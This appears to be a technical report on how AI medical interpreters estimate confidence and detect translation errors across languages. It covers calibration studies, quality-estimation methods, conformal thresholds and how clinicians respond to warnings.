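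Those ECE figures combine all the tasks in a language, and on that measure English, at 5.2%, was worse than the average of the others. When Du and colleagues computed ECE for each task and averaged the results, English scored 7.2% and Thai 9.8%. The two methods can differ because combining answers across tasks can let overconfidence in one task cancel out underconfidence in another. A hospital comparing two products by their ECE would need to know how each company calculated it.

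A developer can also choose a separate threshold for each language. With 500 marked answers per language, Du and colleagues' thresholds gave 94.9% accuracy on new answers, almost exactly the target, and even 50 marked answers gave 93.7%. The drawback is the lower coverage shown in the last column of the table. An interpreter that behaved like these models would flag 15% of its output in English and 40% in Tamil. In Yao and colleagues' study, thresholds aimed at 5% errors in every language also gave English 17 to 19 percentage points more coverage than the average of the other languages.

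They also found that thresholds fitted this way missed the 5% limit about half the time. This is consistent with Du and colleagues' average, because a threshold set to meet the limit exactly will often land slightly on the wrong side of it.

A developer needs more data to be reasonably sure of staying within the limit. To be 90% confident that a system's error rate is below 5%, they need at least 45 accepted answers, even if all of them are correct. This is because a system with a true error rate of 5% would still have about a 10% chance (0.95 to the power of 45) of making no errors in 45 answers. The 14 passages per language in the Feinberg study would be too few even if the app made no mistakes. With 300 marked answers per language, Yao and colleagues could find a threshold that met this standard in 63% of trials for Microsoft's product and 55% for Perplexity's. For OpenAI's, they could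 do so in only 18% of trials, even with 500 answers.

Translating every request into English first reduced the gap between languages in how often correct answers cleared the 0.9 confidence threshold to between 0.8 and 1.4 percentage points. But the products received only the English text, so their confidence couldn't reflect translation mistakes. In Swahili, the error rate among accepted answers rose from 5.8% to 7.1% for OpenAI's product and from 4.0% to 6.1% for Perplexity's. This approach can't work for an interpreter, which has to judge how uncertain the translation itself is.

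Thresholds also determine who gets a human interpreter when there aren't enough. Suppose a hospital ranked all its AI renderings by confidence, whatever the language, and sent the lowest to staff interpreters. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) simulated a similar system, in which small models passed their least confident answers to larger ones. The share passed on differed by up to 30 percentage points between English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. Passing on an equal share from each language removed the difference with little loss of overall accuracy. In a hospital, though, equal shares would be a mistake if the system made many more errors in Tigrinya than in Spanish.

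### What further training can repair

Du and colleagues also did 81 training runs of their own to find out where the losses came from. The losses depended a lot on the base model, the general language model a developer starts from. Before fine-tuning, Google's Gemma 4 was 3.9 points less accurate in Tamil than in English, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 was 21.4 points less accurate.

The published models inherited this difference. The eight built on Qwen3.8 lost 13.6 to 17.8 points in Tamil, while the other 17 lost 2.9 to 5.7. The two groups were nearly the same in Spanish and German, so a hospital that tested products only in those languages would miss the difference.

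Before fine-tuning, Gemma 4 was about as confident in other languages as in English, although it was 2.8 percentage points less accurate in them. Ordinary fine-tuning on 24,000 questions cut its expected calibration error (the average difference between confidence and accuracy) outside English from 17% to about 10%, but the accuracy gap between English and other languages stayed about the same.

Training on Tamil questions helped Qwen3.8, which had the most room to improve. When trained only on English questions, it was 19.6 points less accurate in Tamil than in English. Replacing 2,000 of the 24,000 training questions with Tamil ones reduced the gap to 13.9 points, and replacing 8,000 reduced it to 11.9. The topics of the Tamil questions had little effect. Larger training sets did not close the gap, and neither did adjusting all the model's parameters instead of a small add-on.

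Training Qwen3.8 in English had mixed effects on its accuracy in Tamil. Training on English maths questions raised its accuracy on Tamil maths from 55.7% to 84.3%, even though the training data contained no Tamil maths. But training on English questions about whether a passage was relevant to a search lowered its accuracy on the same task in Tamil from 93.7% to 67.0%, while its accuracy in English changed by no more than three points. A developer who updates an interpreter and retests it only in English could therefore miss a large drop in accuracy in another language, and a confidence threshold chosen before the update might no longer be safe.

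### Confidence in a model's middle layers

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, looked inside language models for the cause of poor calibration. They tested eight families of fairly small models on multiple-choice questions in more than 100 languages. On one test, Meta's LLaMA3 had an expected calibration error of 4.6% in English and an average of 23.1% in 14 other languages.

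LLaMA3 was mostly underconfident outside English. Across all the languages tested, its confidence averaged 36%, but it answered 43% of the questions correctly. Aya, a model designed for many languages, was overconfident in every language tested, including English, with an average confidence of 77% and an accuracy of 49%. Calibration tended to be worse in languages with less text online, but there were exceptions. Alibaba's Qwen3, which was trained on 119 languages, had nearly the same expected calibration error in English (12.1%) as elsewhere (13.7%). So a developer can't assume that a model will be overconfident in a low-resource language, or correct for overconfidence without testing.

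LLaMA3's results in Yoruba, a language of Nigeria and Benin, also show that a low ECE can be misleading. The model's ECE was lower in Yoruba (8.2%) than in French (13.9%). But it got only 27.4% of the Yoruba questions right, barely better than guessing among four options, and its AUROC was 0.58. Its confidence was low on nearly every question, which roughly matched its accuracy but gave little indication of which answers were right.

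A language model processes text through a stack of layers (32 in LLaMA3 and Aya), and developers normally take its confidence from the last one. Zhou and colleagues measured how much probability each earlier layer gave to the model's final answer. Calibration improved up to the last layer in English, but in most other languages it was best a few layers earlier, from about layer 24, and then got worse. They suggest that the earlier layers represent meaning in a form that languages share, and that training mostly on English distorts confidence in the last ones. Their measurements are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

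One method averages, for each language, the layers that are better calibrated than the last one. This cut LLaMA3's average ECE from 22.4% to 6.0%, and adding temperature scaling for each language reduced it to 4.3%. The method also raised the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.73, which means confidence scores better separated right answers from wrong ones. Applying a single temperature for all languages to the last layer made the ECE slightly worse. The method doesn't require retraining, but the developer needs access to the model's inner layers and some marked answers in each language.

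LLaMA3's confidence also tracked its accuracy less closely outside English when it wrote its own answers instead of choosing from a list. On factual questions, its ECE was 17.6% in English and 35.4% in other languages, averaged over four ways of measuring confidence.

Kyriakou and colleagues' work suggests that developers might not need marked answers in every language. They trained a small program to predict from a model's inner layers whether its answer was right. A version trained only on French had an AUROC of 0.82 in both French and Spanish, and 0.73 in Polish. If this worked in Tigrinya, a developer could estimate confidence without any marked Tigrinya answers. But the study covered only six languages, all with plentiful text, and AUROC tended to be lower in languages less like French.

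### Calibration on translation itself

A model's confidence is harder to interpret in translation because a sentence usually has several good translations. If "medicine" and "medication" would both be right, a model may give each a probability of about 0.5. That probability reflects a choice between two correct words, so a warning system that treated it as a sign of error would raise a false alarm.

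*Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) measured calibration on translations from English into Czech, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Chinese. Human annotators had marked the errors in translations by two older models, Aya 23 and Llama 3 70B. The paper compared those marks with the models' confidence in each token, which is a word or part of a word.

The average ECE of the token probabilities was 0.15 for Aya and 0.10 for Llama. A measure of how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens did better, at 0.06 and 0.05. Marashian and colleagues also asked the models how confident they were. Verbal labels for each word, such as "fairly certain", gave an ECE of 0.12 for Aya and 0.09 for Llama, while asking for a number gave 0.26 and 0.24. Llama was generally underconfident, whereas Du and colleagues found overconfidence in decision models.

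A low expected calibration error (ECE), such as 0.05, is easier to achieve when errors are rare. If 97% of tokens are right, a model that gives every token a confidence of 0.97 has an ECE of zero, but its scores do not distinguish wrong tokens from right ones. The confidence measures with the lowest ECE were poor at picking out the wrong tokens, though better than chance.

The probability of a whole translation is not a reliable guide to its quality either. Translation programs usually look for the most probable translation, but searching more thoroughly finds more probable translations that are worse, a known problem that Wu, Lei and Monz (2025) describe in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*. They had models produce several translations of each sentence, scored the translations with a separate quality-estimation program, and trained the models to give better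 ones higher probability. About 2,000 English sentences per language were enough to make the probability as good a guide to quality as some specialised programs. They call this calibration, but it improves the ranking of translations. It doesn't ensure that 90% of translations with 90% confidence are right.

The main results cover languages with plentiful data, such as German, Spanish and Korean. The method also relies on a quality-estimation program that works in the target language, and a developer may not have one for Tigrinya.

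Marashian and colleagues wanted to include low-resource languages but couldn't find enough translations in which people had marked the errors. The usual automatic substitute compares a translation with a reference version and counts the words that would need changing, but its labels often differ from human ones. To find out whether an AI interpreter's confidence in Tigrinya can be trusted, a developer would have to pay people who know both languages to mark the errors in several hundred of its translations.

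## How a system can detect that a rendering may be wrong

During a live consultation, an AI interpreter has no correct translation to compare its own with, so any warning must come from other evidence, such as the probabilities the model computed while translating, a second attempt at the same sentence, or a translation of the rendering back into the original language. Predicting quality this way is called quality estimation.

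Suppose a doctor tells a Tigrinya-speaking patient, "Take one tablet twice a day. Do not take it with ibuprofen." The system translates the first sentence correctly but drops the "not" from the second, so the patient hears an instruction to take the tablet with ibuprofen. The methods below differ a lot in how likely they are to catch this. (The scores in this example are invented.)

### Word-by-word probabilities

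A translation model produces a rendering one token at a time and computes a probability for each token, so the cheapest method is to use those numbers. Developers usually combine them into an average log-probability:

L = (1/T) × Σ log p(y_t | y_1 … y_{t−1}, x)

Here x is the original, y_t is the token in position t, and T is the number of tokens. Dividing by T keeps long sentences from scoring worse just because they are long. Raising e to the power L turns the result back into a typical probability per token.

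Suppose the faulty Tigrinya instruction has ten tokens. Nine have a probability of 0.9, and the verb, which is missing its "not", has 0.4. L is then −0.19, and the typical probability is 0.83. In a correct rendering, every token might have a probability of 0.8 because the model had several good synonyms to choose from. A threshold of 0.82 would flag the correct rendering and miss the dangerous one.

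The system could look at the lowest probability instead of the average, which would catch the 0.4. But it would also flag harmless choices between synonyms.

Neither version can detect an omission directly, because a missing word has no probability. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (Sindhujan, Koushik and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an English sentence about a train fare increase for air-conditioned and first class. The translation into Malayalam, a language of southern India, left out the classes, so the increase seemed to apply to all passengers. A model could give every word of that translation a high probability.

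In the 2025 contest at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), one team used average token probability as a quality score, after adjusting a model to make its probabilities track quality better. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025) compared this method and dozens of others with human raters. One measure was how often a program ranked two translations of the same passage in the same order as the human raters, with an allowance for ties. Averaged over 14 language pairs, the probability method scored 0.464, while a control program that saw the translation without the original scored 0.494.

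### Several attempts at the same sentence

A system can also translate the sentence several times, picking tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, and check whether the versions agree. If six of ten attempts say "do not take it with ibuprofen" and four say "take it with ibuprofen", the system has good reason to ask a person to check. With K attempts, a simple agreement score is the average similarity over all pairs:

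A = 2 / (K(K − 1)) × Σ similarity(y_i, y_j), for every pair i < j

The similarity measure matters more than the number of attempts. A measure that counts shared words would treat a change from "tablet" to "pill" as a disagreement, but a missing "not" would barely change the score. A measure based on meaning avoids this, but it needs a program that can compare meanings in Tigrinya. The developer could instead translate all the attempts into English and compare those, but the translation could add new errors.

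Repeated sampling is good at finding guesses, because a model with no basis for choosing a word will probably choose differently the next time. But if the model learned the wrong Tigrinya word for "tablet" from bad training sentences, it may produce that word in every attempt, and repeated sampling will not detect the error.

Comparing translations from different companies' systems helps detect errors, as long as the systems weren't trained on the same bad sentences. PolyCand-2, a WMT entry, scored each translation with the help of two others from different systems. It agreed with human raters slightly more often than CometKiwi, a similar program that uses only one translation (0.506 against 0.484). The two programs were also trained differently, so the extra translations may not account for the whole difference.

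### Trained quality-estimation models

COMET-QE, CometKiwi and xCOMET score a translation using only the original and the translation. A multilingual language model turns both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and a final layer, trained on translations that people have rated, turns those numbers into a score. xCOMET also marks words that may be wrong and grades each error as minor, major or critical. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes two newer programs from Google, both built on its Gemma 3 model. MetricX-25 gives a score, and GemSpanEval marks errors with their type and severity.

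Someone has to decide what a score means, because it isn't a probability of being right. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) did this for COMET-QE, whose scores run from −1 to 1, by using a bilingual physician's judgements of 125 translated sentences to choose cut-offs. Translations scoring above 0.101 counted as consistent with the original, and those below 0.072 as missing significant parts. The middle category, for translations that kept most of the meaning, was only 0.029 wide, so a tiny change in score could move a sentence from the best category to the worst.

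They then tested the labels on 28 sentences from emergency department discharge instructions, deliberately chosen to be difficult and translated into Chinese by Google Translate. Bilingual physicians judged that nine of the translations posed a moderate to life-threatening risk. COMET-QE rated two of the nine as consistent and five as keeping most of the meaning. Only two, including the life-threatening one, got the lowest label.

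COMET-QE is an old model, and *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2026) notes that trained quality estimators had caught up with programs that compare a translation with a correct one. The estimators fell behind again in the 2025 contest, for which the organisers had picked harder and longer passages and added languages. An interpreter needs judgments of individual passages, and simple comparisons with a correct translation made these better than any program working without one. Large language models such as GPT-4.1 beat those comparisons at ranking whole translation systems, even without seeing a correct translation.

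Lavie and colleagues also tested whether programs could find catastrophic translations, meaning those that human raters had scored below 10 out of 100. The table gives F1, which is high only if a program catches most of the bad translations and raises few false alarms. Bhojpuri is a language of India and Nepal with tens of millions of speakers but little training data.

| Translation from English into | Second human rater | Claude 4 | CometKiwi | Control that sees only the original |
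|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 98% | 77% | 84% | 76% |
| Serbian | 86% | 73% | 55% | 8% |
| Bhojpuri | 78% | 61% | 58% | 18% |
| Icelandic | 46% | 49% | 41% | 26% |
| Estonian | 24% | 19% | 14% | 14% |
| Russian | 13% | 16% | 13% | 13% |

The Arabic figures are less impressive than they look because the control, which never saw the translations, scored 76%. A program that flagged everything would get the same score if about 61% of the translations were catastrophic. Many of them were in Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, and a second human rater spotted this almost every time. Some Serbian translations were in the wrong script, and some Bhojpuri ones mixed languages. An interpreter that answered a Dari speaker in Iranian Persian would make the same kind of mistake.

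In Russian, the second human rater did no better than the control, so people hardly agreed on which translations were catastrophic. The organisers gave each program the threshold that produced its best F1, an advantage it wouldn't have in a clinic. But the models are from 2025, and current ones may do better.

Results for Malayalam are also weak. Sindhujan and colleagues had three people rate each of 5,000 machine translations from English, and tested scoring programs on 1,000 of them. The rank correlation with the human ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, was 0.474 for CometKiwi and 0.352 for xCOMET. The team's own model reached 0.571, but its prompt included human annotators' remarks about each translation, such as "Missed some parts". Without those remarks, the same method reached 0.241, which is the relevant figure for live interpreting because no annotators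 are available.

### Comparing a back-translation

A program can translate the rendering back into English and compare the result with what the doctor said. Both texts are in English, so the user doesn't need to know Tigrinya and the comparison program doesn't need to process it.

The doctor's instruction would come back as "Take one tablet twice a day. Take it with ibuprofen." A person would see the problem at once, but an automatic comparison may not. The back-translation consists of ten of the original's twelve words, so its word-overlap score (F1 again) is 0.91. A good rendering might come back as "Have one pill two times daily. Avoid using it with ibuprofen," which shares only four words with the original and scores 0.35.

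More sophisticated methods compare the meanings of words in context, which helps match "pill" with "tablet". They can still give two sentences a high similarity score when the only difference is "not".

Back-translation can also create or hide errors. If the Tigrinya was right but the translation back into English was wrong, the doctor gets a false alarm. Hidden errors are more dangerous. If the Tigrinya left out the "not" in a warning against combining medicines, a model that has seen many such warnings might restore it in the English because the sentence is more probable with it. If the same system translates in both directions, it may also have learned to pair "tablet" with the same wrong Tigrinya word each way, in which case the English will match the original.

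When the patient speaks, back-translation produces Tigrinya. The patient could read it or listen to it, but the doctor wouldn't understand it, so the check has to involve the patient.

### Asking questions about the original and the back-translation

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, tried to make the comparison concentrate on facts. Their method has five steps:

1. A language model lists the individual facts in the original, and a second program discards any that contradict it.
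2. A language model writes questions about those facts.
3. It answers the questions from the original.
4. It answers them again from a back-translation of the rendering.
5. A program compares each pair of answers and averages the similarities.

As a formula, with N questions and D for the similarity of two answers:

AskQE = (1/N) × Σ D(answer from the original, answer from the back-translation)

For the doctor's instruction, the questions might be "How many tablets?", "How often?" and "Can the patient take it with ibuprofen?" The answers to the first two questions match, but the answers to the third are "no" and "yes". The average score of 0.67 doesn't seem alarming, but the mismatched pair shows the doctor which part of the instruction went wrong.

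The check works only if the questions are well chosen. If the question had been "What should the patient not take it with?", the model might well have answered "ibuprofen" both times, because the question already contains the missing "not".

In a test with artificial errors in COVID-19 texts, in languages including Tagalog and Hindi, AskQE separated serious from trivial mistakes well. The average score was 0.815 for translations with a spelling mistake and 0.496 for those with a changed meaning. With real errors in biomedical translations, the gap was much smaller: translations with a critical error averaged 0.688, and those with only neutral remarks averaged 0.736. All five languages in the biomedical test, including German and Chinese, have plentiful data.

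Ki and colleagues also simulated a decision to accept or reject each translation. AskQE agreed with the verdict based on professional annotations 75.8% of the time, ahead of an automatic back-translation comparison (68.9%), xCOMET (63.8%) and an earlier MetricX (59.6%). But a cruder rule, which rejected a translation only if it had more than five mismatched answers, got 74.2%. Translations had only 3.4 questions each on average, so that rule can't have rejected many. Accepting everything would probably have scored nearly as well while catching no errors.

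Ki and colleagues tested only translations from English. To check a translation of a patient's Tigrinya, the model would have to write its questions and find the answers in Tigrinya, which it handles less well than English.

### Asking a language model to judge

The simplest method to set up is prompting a language model. With a common prompt, which *ALOPE* (2025) reproduces, the model receives the original and the translation and scores the translation from 0 ("no meaning preserved") to 100 ("perfect meaning and grammar"). A developer can also prompt the translation model to state its confidence in numbers or words.

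The wording and set-up of the prompt matter a lot. Among the programs in the WMT contest that had no correct translation to compare against, GEMBA-v2, based on GPT-4.1 mini, agreed most often with human raters on how to order translations of the same passage (0.533). The larger GPT-4.1 with a plain prompt scored 0.489, and Claude 4 scored 0.352. But Claude 4 was much better at finding catastrophic translations into Bhojpuri, with an F1 of 61% against GEMBA-v2's 25%, so GEMBA-v2 would have been a poor choice for a hospital with Bhojpuri-speaking patients despite its higher contest score.

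A model that gives most translations similar scores can rank them poorly and still detect a disastrous one. Patil Gurav, Ranu and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Specific Quality Estimation for Machine Translation in Low-Resource Scenarios*, describe this bunching of scores as a known weakness. They tested language models on translations from English into Indian languages, including patient leaflets and public health advice. With a plain prompt, the better of two Gemini models had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.81 in Marathi, 0.37 in Tamil, 0.35 in Gujarati and 0.13 in Hindi. Hindi has the most data of the four, so a shortage of data can't fully explain the low correlations.

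Adding a few marked examples and a scoring guide raised the Hindi figure to 0.42 but lowered the Tamil figure to −0.04, which is no better than random. In legal texts, the same additions raised the Telugu figure from 0.11 to 0.53. So a developer can't assume that the best prompt for one language or subject will also be the best for others.

In Patil Gurav and colleagues' healthcare results, models with downloadable weights had higher average correlations than closed models, which are available only through a company's servers. This was true with all three kinds of prompt, for example 0.51 against 0.41 with the plain one, and it conflicts with their conclusion that closed models are the most reliable choice. The comparison slightly favours the open models, since each figure is the best result among four open models but only two closed ones. That open models work at all matters to a clinic,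 because it could run one on its own computers without sending patients' words to another company.

They also trained a small open model to predict the ratings, using its inner layers instead of only the last one. In one set-up for Marathi tourism texts, the correlation rose from 0.05 at the last layer to 0.67 ten layers earlier. For healthcare texts, the average correlation rose only from 0.28 to 0.33.

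### Finding invented content

Machine translation of low-resource languages sometimes fails completely. In the WMT translations into Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, human raters often marked a whole passage as an error, frequently because the system had made it up.

Simple checks can find some of these errors. WMT (2026) introduced a contest for programs to pick out translations with no errors, and it suggests comparing the lengths of the original and the translation, or running a program that identifies the language. An interpreter that turns four words into forty, or answers in Amharic when the patient asked for Tigrinya, would fail one of these checks whatever probability it gave its output. A developer could also require every number and drug name in the original to appear in the rendering.

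Short, plausible inventions are harder to detect. If a system adds that a patient bought her tablets at a particular pharmacy, the length hardly changes and the sentence reads well. Lavie and colleagues report that automatic evaluators are still vulnerable to fluent text that is unrelated to the original. Repeated sampling may help, because an invented pharmacy will often change or disappear in the next attempt. AskQE could miss it because its questions come from the original, which never mentioned a pharmacy. To catch the addition, the developer would have to generate questions from the back-translation too.

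A detector of invented content that works in one language may also fail in the next, as the HalOmi tests showed.

### Conformal prediction

All these methods produce a score. Conformal prediction can set a threshold for any of these scores with a mathematical guarantee, such as catching at least 90% of critical errors on average.

The developer collects n renderings that people have found to contain a critical error, and records the confidence score the detector gave each one, from the lowest, s_(1), to the highest, s_(n). To miss at most a share α of future errors, the threshold is

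q = s_(k), where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With 49 faulty renderings and α = 0.1, k is 50 × 0.9 = 45, so the system warns whenever its confidence is at or below the 45th lowest score. A new faulty rendering has at least a 90% chance of scoring at or below that threshold, because it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of the old ones.

The formula needs at least nine faulty renderings for a 90% guarantee, because with fewer, k is larger than n. Feinberg and colleagues found eight clinically significant errors in Burmese and seven in Swahili, so their study would fall just short in each language. The guarantee is an average over possible samples of errors, so even with nine there is a one in ten chance that the threshold will catch fewer than 77% of future ones.

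The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms. If the detector's scores in Tigrinya had no relation to accuracy, the threshold would still catch 90% of the errors, but it would also flag about 90% of the correct renderings. Conformal prediction can't improve a poor detector, but it makes one easy to notice because users will see warnings almost constantly.

It also assumes that future errors resemble the collected ones. A new dialect, a noisier clinic or a software update can break that assumption. The assumption can also fail for one language when the collected errors come from several. Suppose 80% of the collected errors are in Spanish and 20% in Tigrinya. A threshold that caught 96% of the Spanish errors and 66% of the Tigrinya ones would catch 90% overall and meet the guarantee, but 34% of the Tigrinya errors would go through without a warning. The developer therefore has to collect errors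 and set a threshold for each language separately.

### When the system mishears

In an interpreter built as a chain of programs, every check described so far starts from the transcript, so it can miss errors in speech recognition. If a doctor says "fifteen milligrams" and the recogniser outputs "fifty", the translation program can translate "fifty" correctly and assign that translation a probability of 0.98. The back-translation will contain "fifty", AskQE will find matching answers, and a trained estimator will give a high score, because the translation matches the incorrect transcript.

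Only the speech recogniser's probabilities for competing transcripts can provide a warning. Suppose it assigns 0.55 to "fifty" and 0.45 to "fifteen", and the translator assigns 0.98 to its translation of "fifty". The chance that the patient hears the right dose is then about 0.55 × 0.98, or 0.54. A system that showed only the translator's 0.98 would greatly overstate that chance.

A better design would translate both transcripts and check whether the difference matters. If they differ only in an "um", the renderings will be the same and the system can stay silent. But "fifteen" and "fifty" produce different doses, so the system should ask the doctor, who can easily say which is right. Conformal prediction can also help by listing enough alternatives to include the true word 90% of the time.

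The recogniser's probabilities can be wrong too. Recognisers favour likely word sequences, so an unusual drug name may come out as a common word with high confidence. Some produce complete sentences from silence or background noise. If a Tigrinya recogniser was trained on few voices, its training data may include hardly any elderly speakers or regional accents. Although the doctor can check the transcript of her own speech, she can't check the patient's, and neither can a patient who can't read.

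A model that translates speech directly into speech may produce no transcript, so a detector has to compare the audio directly or make its own transcript, which may add new errors. The International Conference on Spoken Language Translation (IWSLT) ran a contest for such detectors in 2026, the *Speech Translation Metrics track*, which scored them on choosing the best of several translations of the same speech and on ranking whole systems. A detector could do well at both and still be unable to tell whether the one rendering a patient hears is safe.

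### Detectors with the same gaps as the translator

A second program that checks for errors is useful only if it detects ones the first program missed. Suppose a Tigrinya system makes 20 errors in 100 renderings, and the detector catches 80% of errors in languages that are well represented in its training data. At that rate, it would miss four of the 20. But if 15 of the errors come from medical words that appear in neither program's training data, and the detector catches only three of those and four of the other five, it misses 13.

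A translator and a detector built by different companies may well share the same gaps, because developers working on low-resource languages draw on the same few sources. For many of these languages, much of the available translated text is religious or comes from a handful of websites.

Trained estimators also need human ratings of translations, which are even scarcer than the translations themselves. CometKiwi was trained on more than 940,000 ratings, but they cover only 38 language pairs, and Sindhujan and colleagues could find no public set for English to Malayalam before they made one. *ALOPE* points out that Hindi and Estonian have a moderate amount of data for translation but little for quality estimation. So a company can offer an interpreter in many languages for which nobody has trained an estimator.

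A detector may learn only that translations into a rare language are usually bad. Lavie and colleagues warn that trained programs tend to follow the general quality of translations into a language, giving lower and more erratic scores when the language has little data. An interpreter that relied on such a program might flag nearly every sentence in Tigrinya. The flags would fairly reflect the overall quality of the translations, but they wouldn't help anyone find the sentence about ibuprofen.

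The best remedies add information that the translator lacked. A list of drug names and dosing phrases, written by Tigrinya-speaking pharmacists, would catch some errors that no amount of resampling could. A few hundred marked renderings from real clinics would also help in this way, as would asking the patient to restate the instruction in her own words.

### The delay each method adds

Word probabilities from the translation model and the speech recogniser add almost no delay, because both have already computed them. A conformal threshold adds none either, since the developer calculates it in advance. Length and language checks take a few milliseconds.

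Repeated sampling adds more computation than delay because ten attempts can run at the same time. The wait is roughly the time the slowest attempt takes, plus the time needed to compare them. Back-translation can't start until the rendering is finished. AskQE then also has to answer its questions, though it can write them while the translation is still running.

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, timed four kinds of feedback on 20 short English texts and their Spanish translations.

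| Feedback | Time reported | Per text, if the time covers all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Back-translation by Google Translate | 1 min 24 s | 4.2 s |
| Explanation by a language model (Llama 3 70B) | 1 min 56 s | 5.8 s |
| Questions and answers from AskQE | 3 min 48 s | 11.4 s |
| Error marks from the largest xCOMET | 3 min 52 s | 11.6 s |

The times are described as averages, but it is unclear whether each covers one text or all 20. They are almost certainly totals for all 20, because Google Translate doesn't take 84 seconds to translate a sentence. The language model ran on eight graphics processors and xCOMET on three. A company with faster equipment and smaller models could cut the times considerably.

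Even so, eleven seconds is a long silence in a conversation, and ByteDance advertises a total delay of three seconds for its interpreter. A developer could run the fast checks on every sentence and the slow ones only on sentences that contain a dose, a negative or a request for consent. That would delay the ibuprofen warning by several seconds, but not the greeting.

Alternatively, the system can play the rendering immediately and check it afterwards, which is the only option in simultaneous interpreting. If it finds an error, it can only correct itself, as a human interpreter does, and it has to do so before the patient leaves with the tablets.

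## What people do when a translation carries a warning

Suppose an AI interpreter detects that it may have dropped the "not" from a doctor's instruction about ibuprofen, and it shows the doctor a warning. The warning makes the patient safer only if the doctor notices it, believes it and acts on it, for example by repeating the instruction in simpler words. The doctor also has to keep trusting the correct translations, or the appointment will take too long.

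Researchers have studied how people make these decisions mostly with written translations, languages that have plenty of data, and participants who speak English.

### Measuring reliance

Appropriate reliance means using translations that are good enough and rejecting those that aren't. Over-reliance usually means using bad translations, and under-reliance means rejecting good ones.

Ki and colleagues use "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" to describe trust in the feedback about a translation rather than in the translation itself. In their study, a person over-relies if she changes a right decision to a wrong one after seeing the feedback, and under-relies if she keeps a wrong decision. Someone who would share a dangerous translation both before and after seeing a warning therefore counts as under-reliant, even though she trusted the translation too much.

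A common way to score decisions is confidence-weighted accuracy, which Mehandru and colleagues borrowed from educational testing. After each decision, the participant rates her confidence c from 1 to 5. With S decisions, her score is

CWA = (1/S) × Σ (±c/5)

A right decision adds to the score and a wrong one subtracts from it, by 1 at full confidence and by 0.2 at the lowest.

The formula weights every mistake equally, however dangerous. Suppose a doctor sees 20 translations, 18 good and two dangerous, and her confidence is always 4. If she accepts them all, she scores (18 − 2) × 0.8 / 20 = 0.64. If she rejects both dangerous translations and four good ones, she scores only (16 − 4) × 0.8 / 20 = 0.48, although her patients would surely prefer the second approach.

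### Reading a translation without a warning

In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025), Xiao, Zhang and colleagues studied what people do when a translation carries no warning. They asked 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington to help a fictional Spanish speaker find something she had lost. Each visitor read four short messages in Spanish with English translations, and chose which of two pictures matched each message. The second and third translations contained errors. In one, a sentence meaning "I stepped on letters and signs in many languages" became "Write letters and signs of many languages". The correct picture showed a floor with characters on it, and the other showed notes stuck to a wall.

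Visitors who knew no Spanish did not notice any kind of error, not even clumsy English such as "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase", which other English speakers had spotted when asked only about the English. Visitors who knew some Spanish noticed clumsy wording but not wrong meanings. Both groups chose the wrong picture more often when the error was misleading, and were no less confident in those choices.

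So a patient may notice that the Tigrinya is awkward without taking it as a sign of a mistake. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who didn't know Spanish relied on bad translations mainly because they had no way to check them and nothing else to go on, rather than because they believed them. The stakes in that study were low, and a doctor would presumably take more care, but a doctor who speaks no Tigrinya has no way to check the translation either.

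A clinician who sees a warning may not have an alternative. Deng, Mehandru and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation*, interviewed 20 American clinicians, who generally called an interpreter when they could. One family doctor described using Google Translate "out of sheer desperation", usually for rarer languages, after waiting 15 minutes on hold at six in the morning. Telling this doctor to find a human interpreter doesn't help her, but a warning that identifies the doubtful sentence might. Deng and colleagues also point out that people who are used to good translations in one language may trust the tool just as much when they switch to a language with less data.

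### Doctors with quality labels or back-translations

Mehandru and colleagues tested two kinds of help on 65 doctors in the United States who knew no Chinese. The doctors read the same 28 discharge sentences on which the team had checked COMET-QE's labels, along with Google's Chinese translations, and decided whether they would give each translation to a patient who read only Chinese. They judged all the translations once without help. Then 30 of them did so again with the COMET-QE labels, and the other 35 with a back-translation into English.

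The labels improved the doctors' decisions overall, raising their confidence-weighted accuracy from 11.2 to 19.6 on a scale from −100 to 100. With back-translations it went from 7.9 to 8.6, which could easily be chance. But the doctors who saw back-translations were much better at catching dangerous mistakes.

| Subject of the instruction | Risk from the faulty translation | Right decisions with back-translation | Right decisions with quality label |
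|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of a fainting episode | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Drinking fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Not drinking or driving on a painkiller | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Draining of a knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Restarting epilepsy medicines | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |

Two of the nine harmful translations were labelled consistent with the original. Both of the high-risk ones, about the knee and the antibiotics, got the middle label, "retains most of the meaning". That wording is reassuring only if the missing part is something minor like a greeting, and not a dose. Nearly half of the doctors who saw this label on the antibiotic instruction would have handed it over.

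The doctors with labels scored higher overall because they were better at accepting the 15 adequate translations, and confidence-weighted accuracy counts a needless rejection as heavily as a missed overdose. A good translation can read oddly when translated back into English, and doctors who saw odd English probably withheld some translations that were fine.

Which kind of help is better depends on what the doctor has to do after a rejection. She can tolerate many needless rejections if she only has to rephrase a sentence, but fewer if she has to wait an hour for an interpreter. During a wait that long, the patient may leave without any instructions they can read.

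The doctors preferred the labels, although they were the worse safeguard. Doctors who saw labels gave an average rating of 2.6 out of 5 for how confident they would be using the tool at work, compared with 1.6 for those who saw back-translations. A hospital that chose between the two by asking its staff would probably buy the labels.

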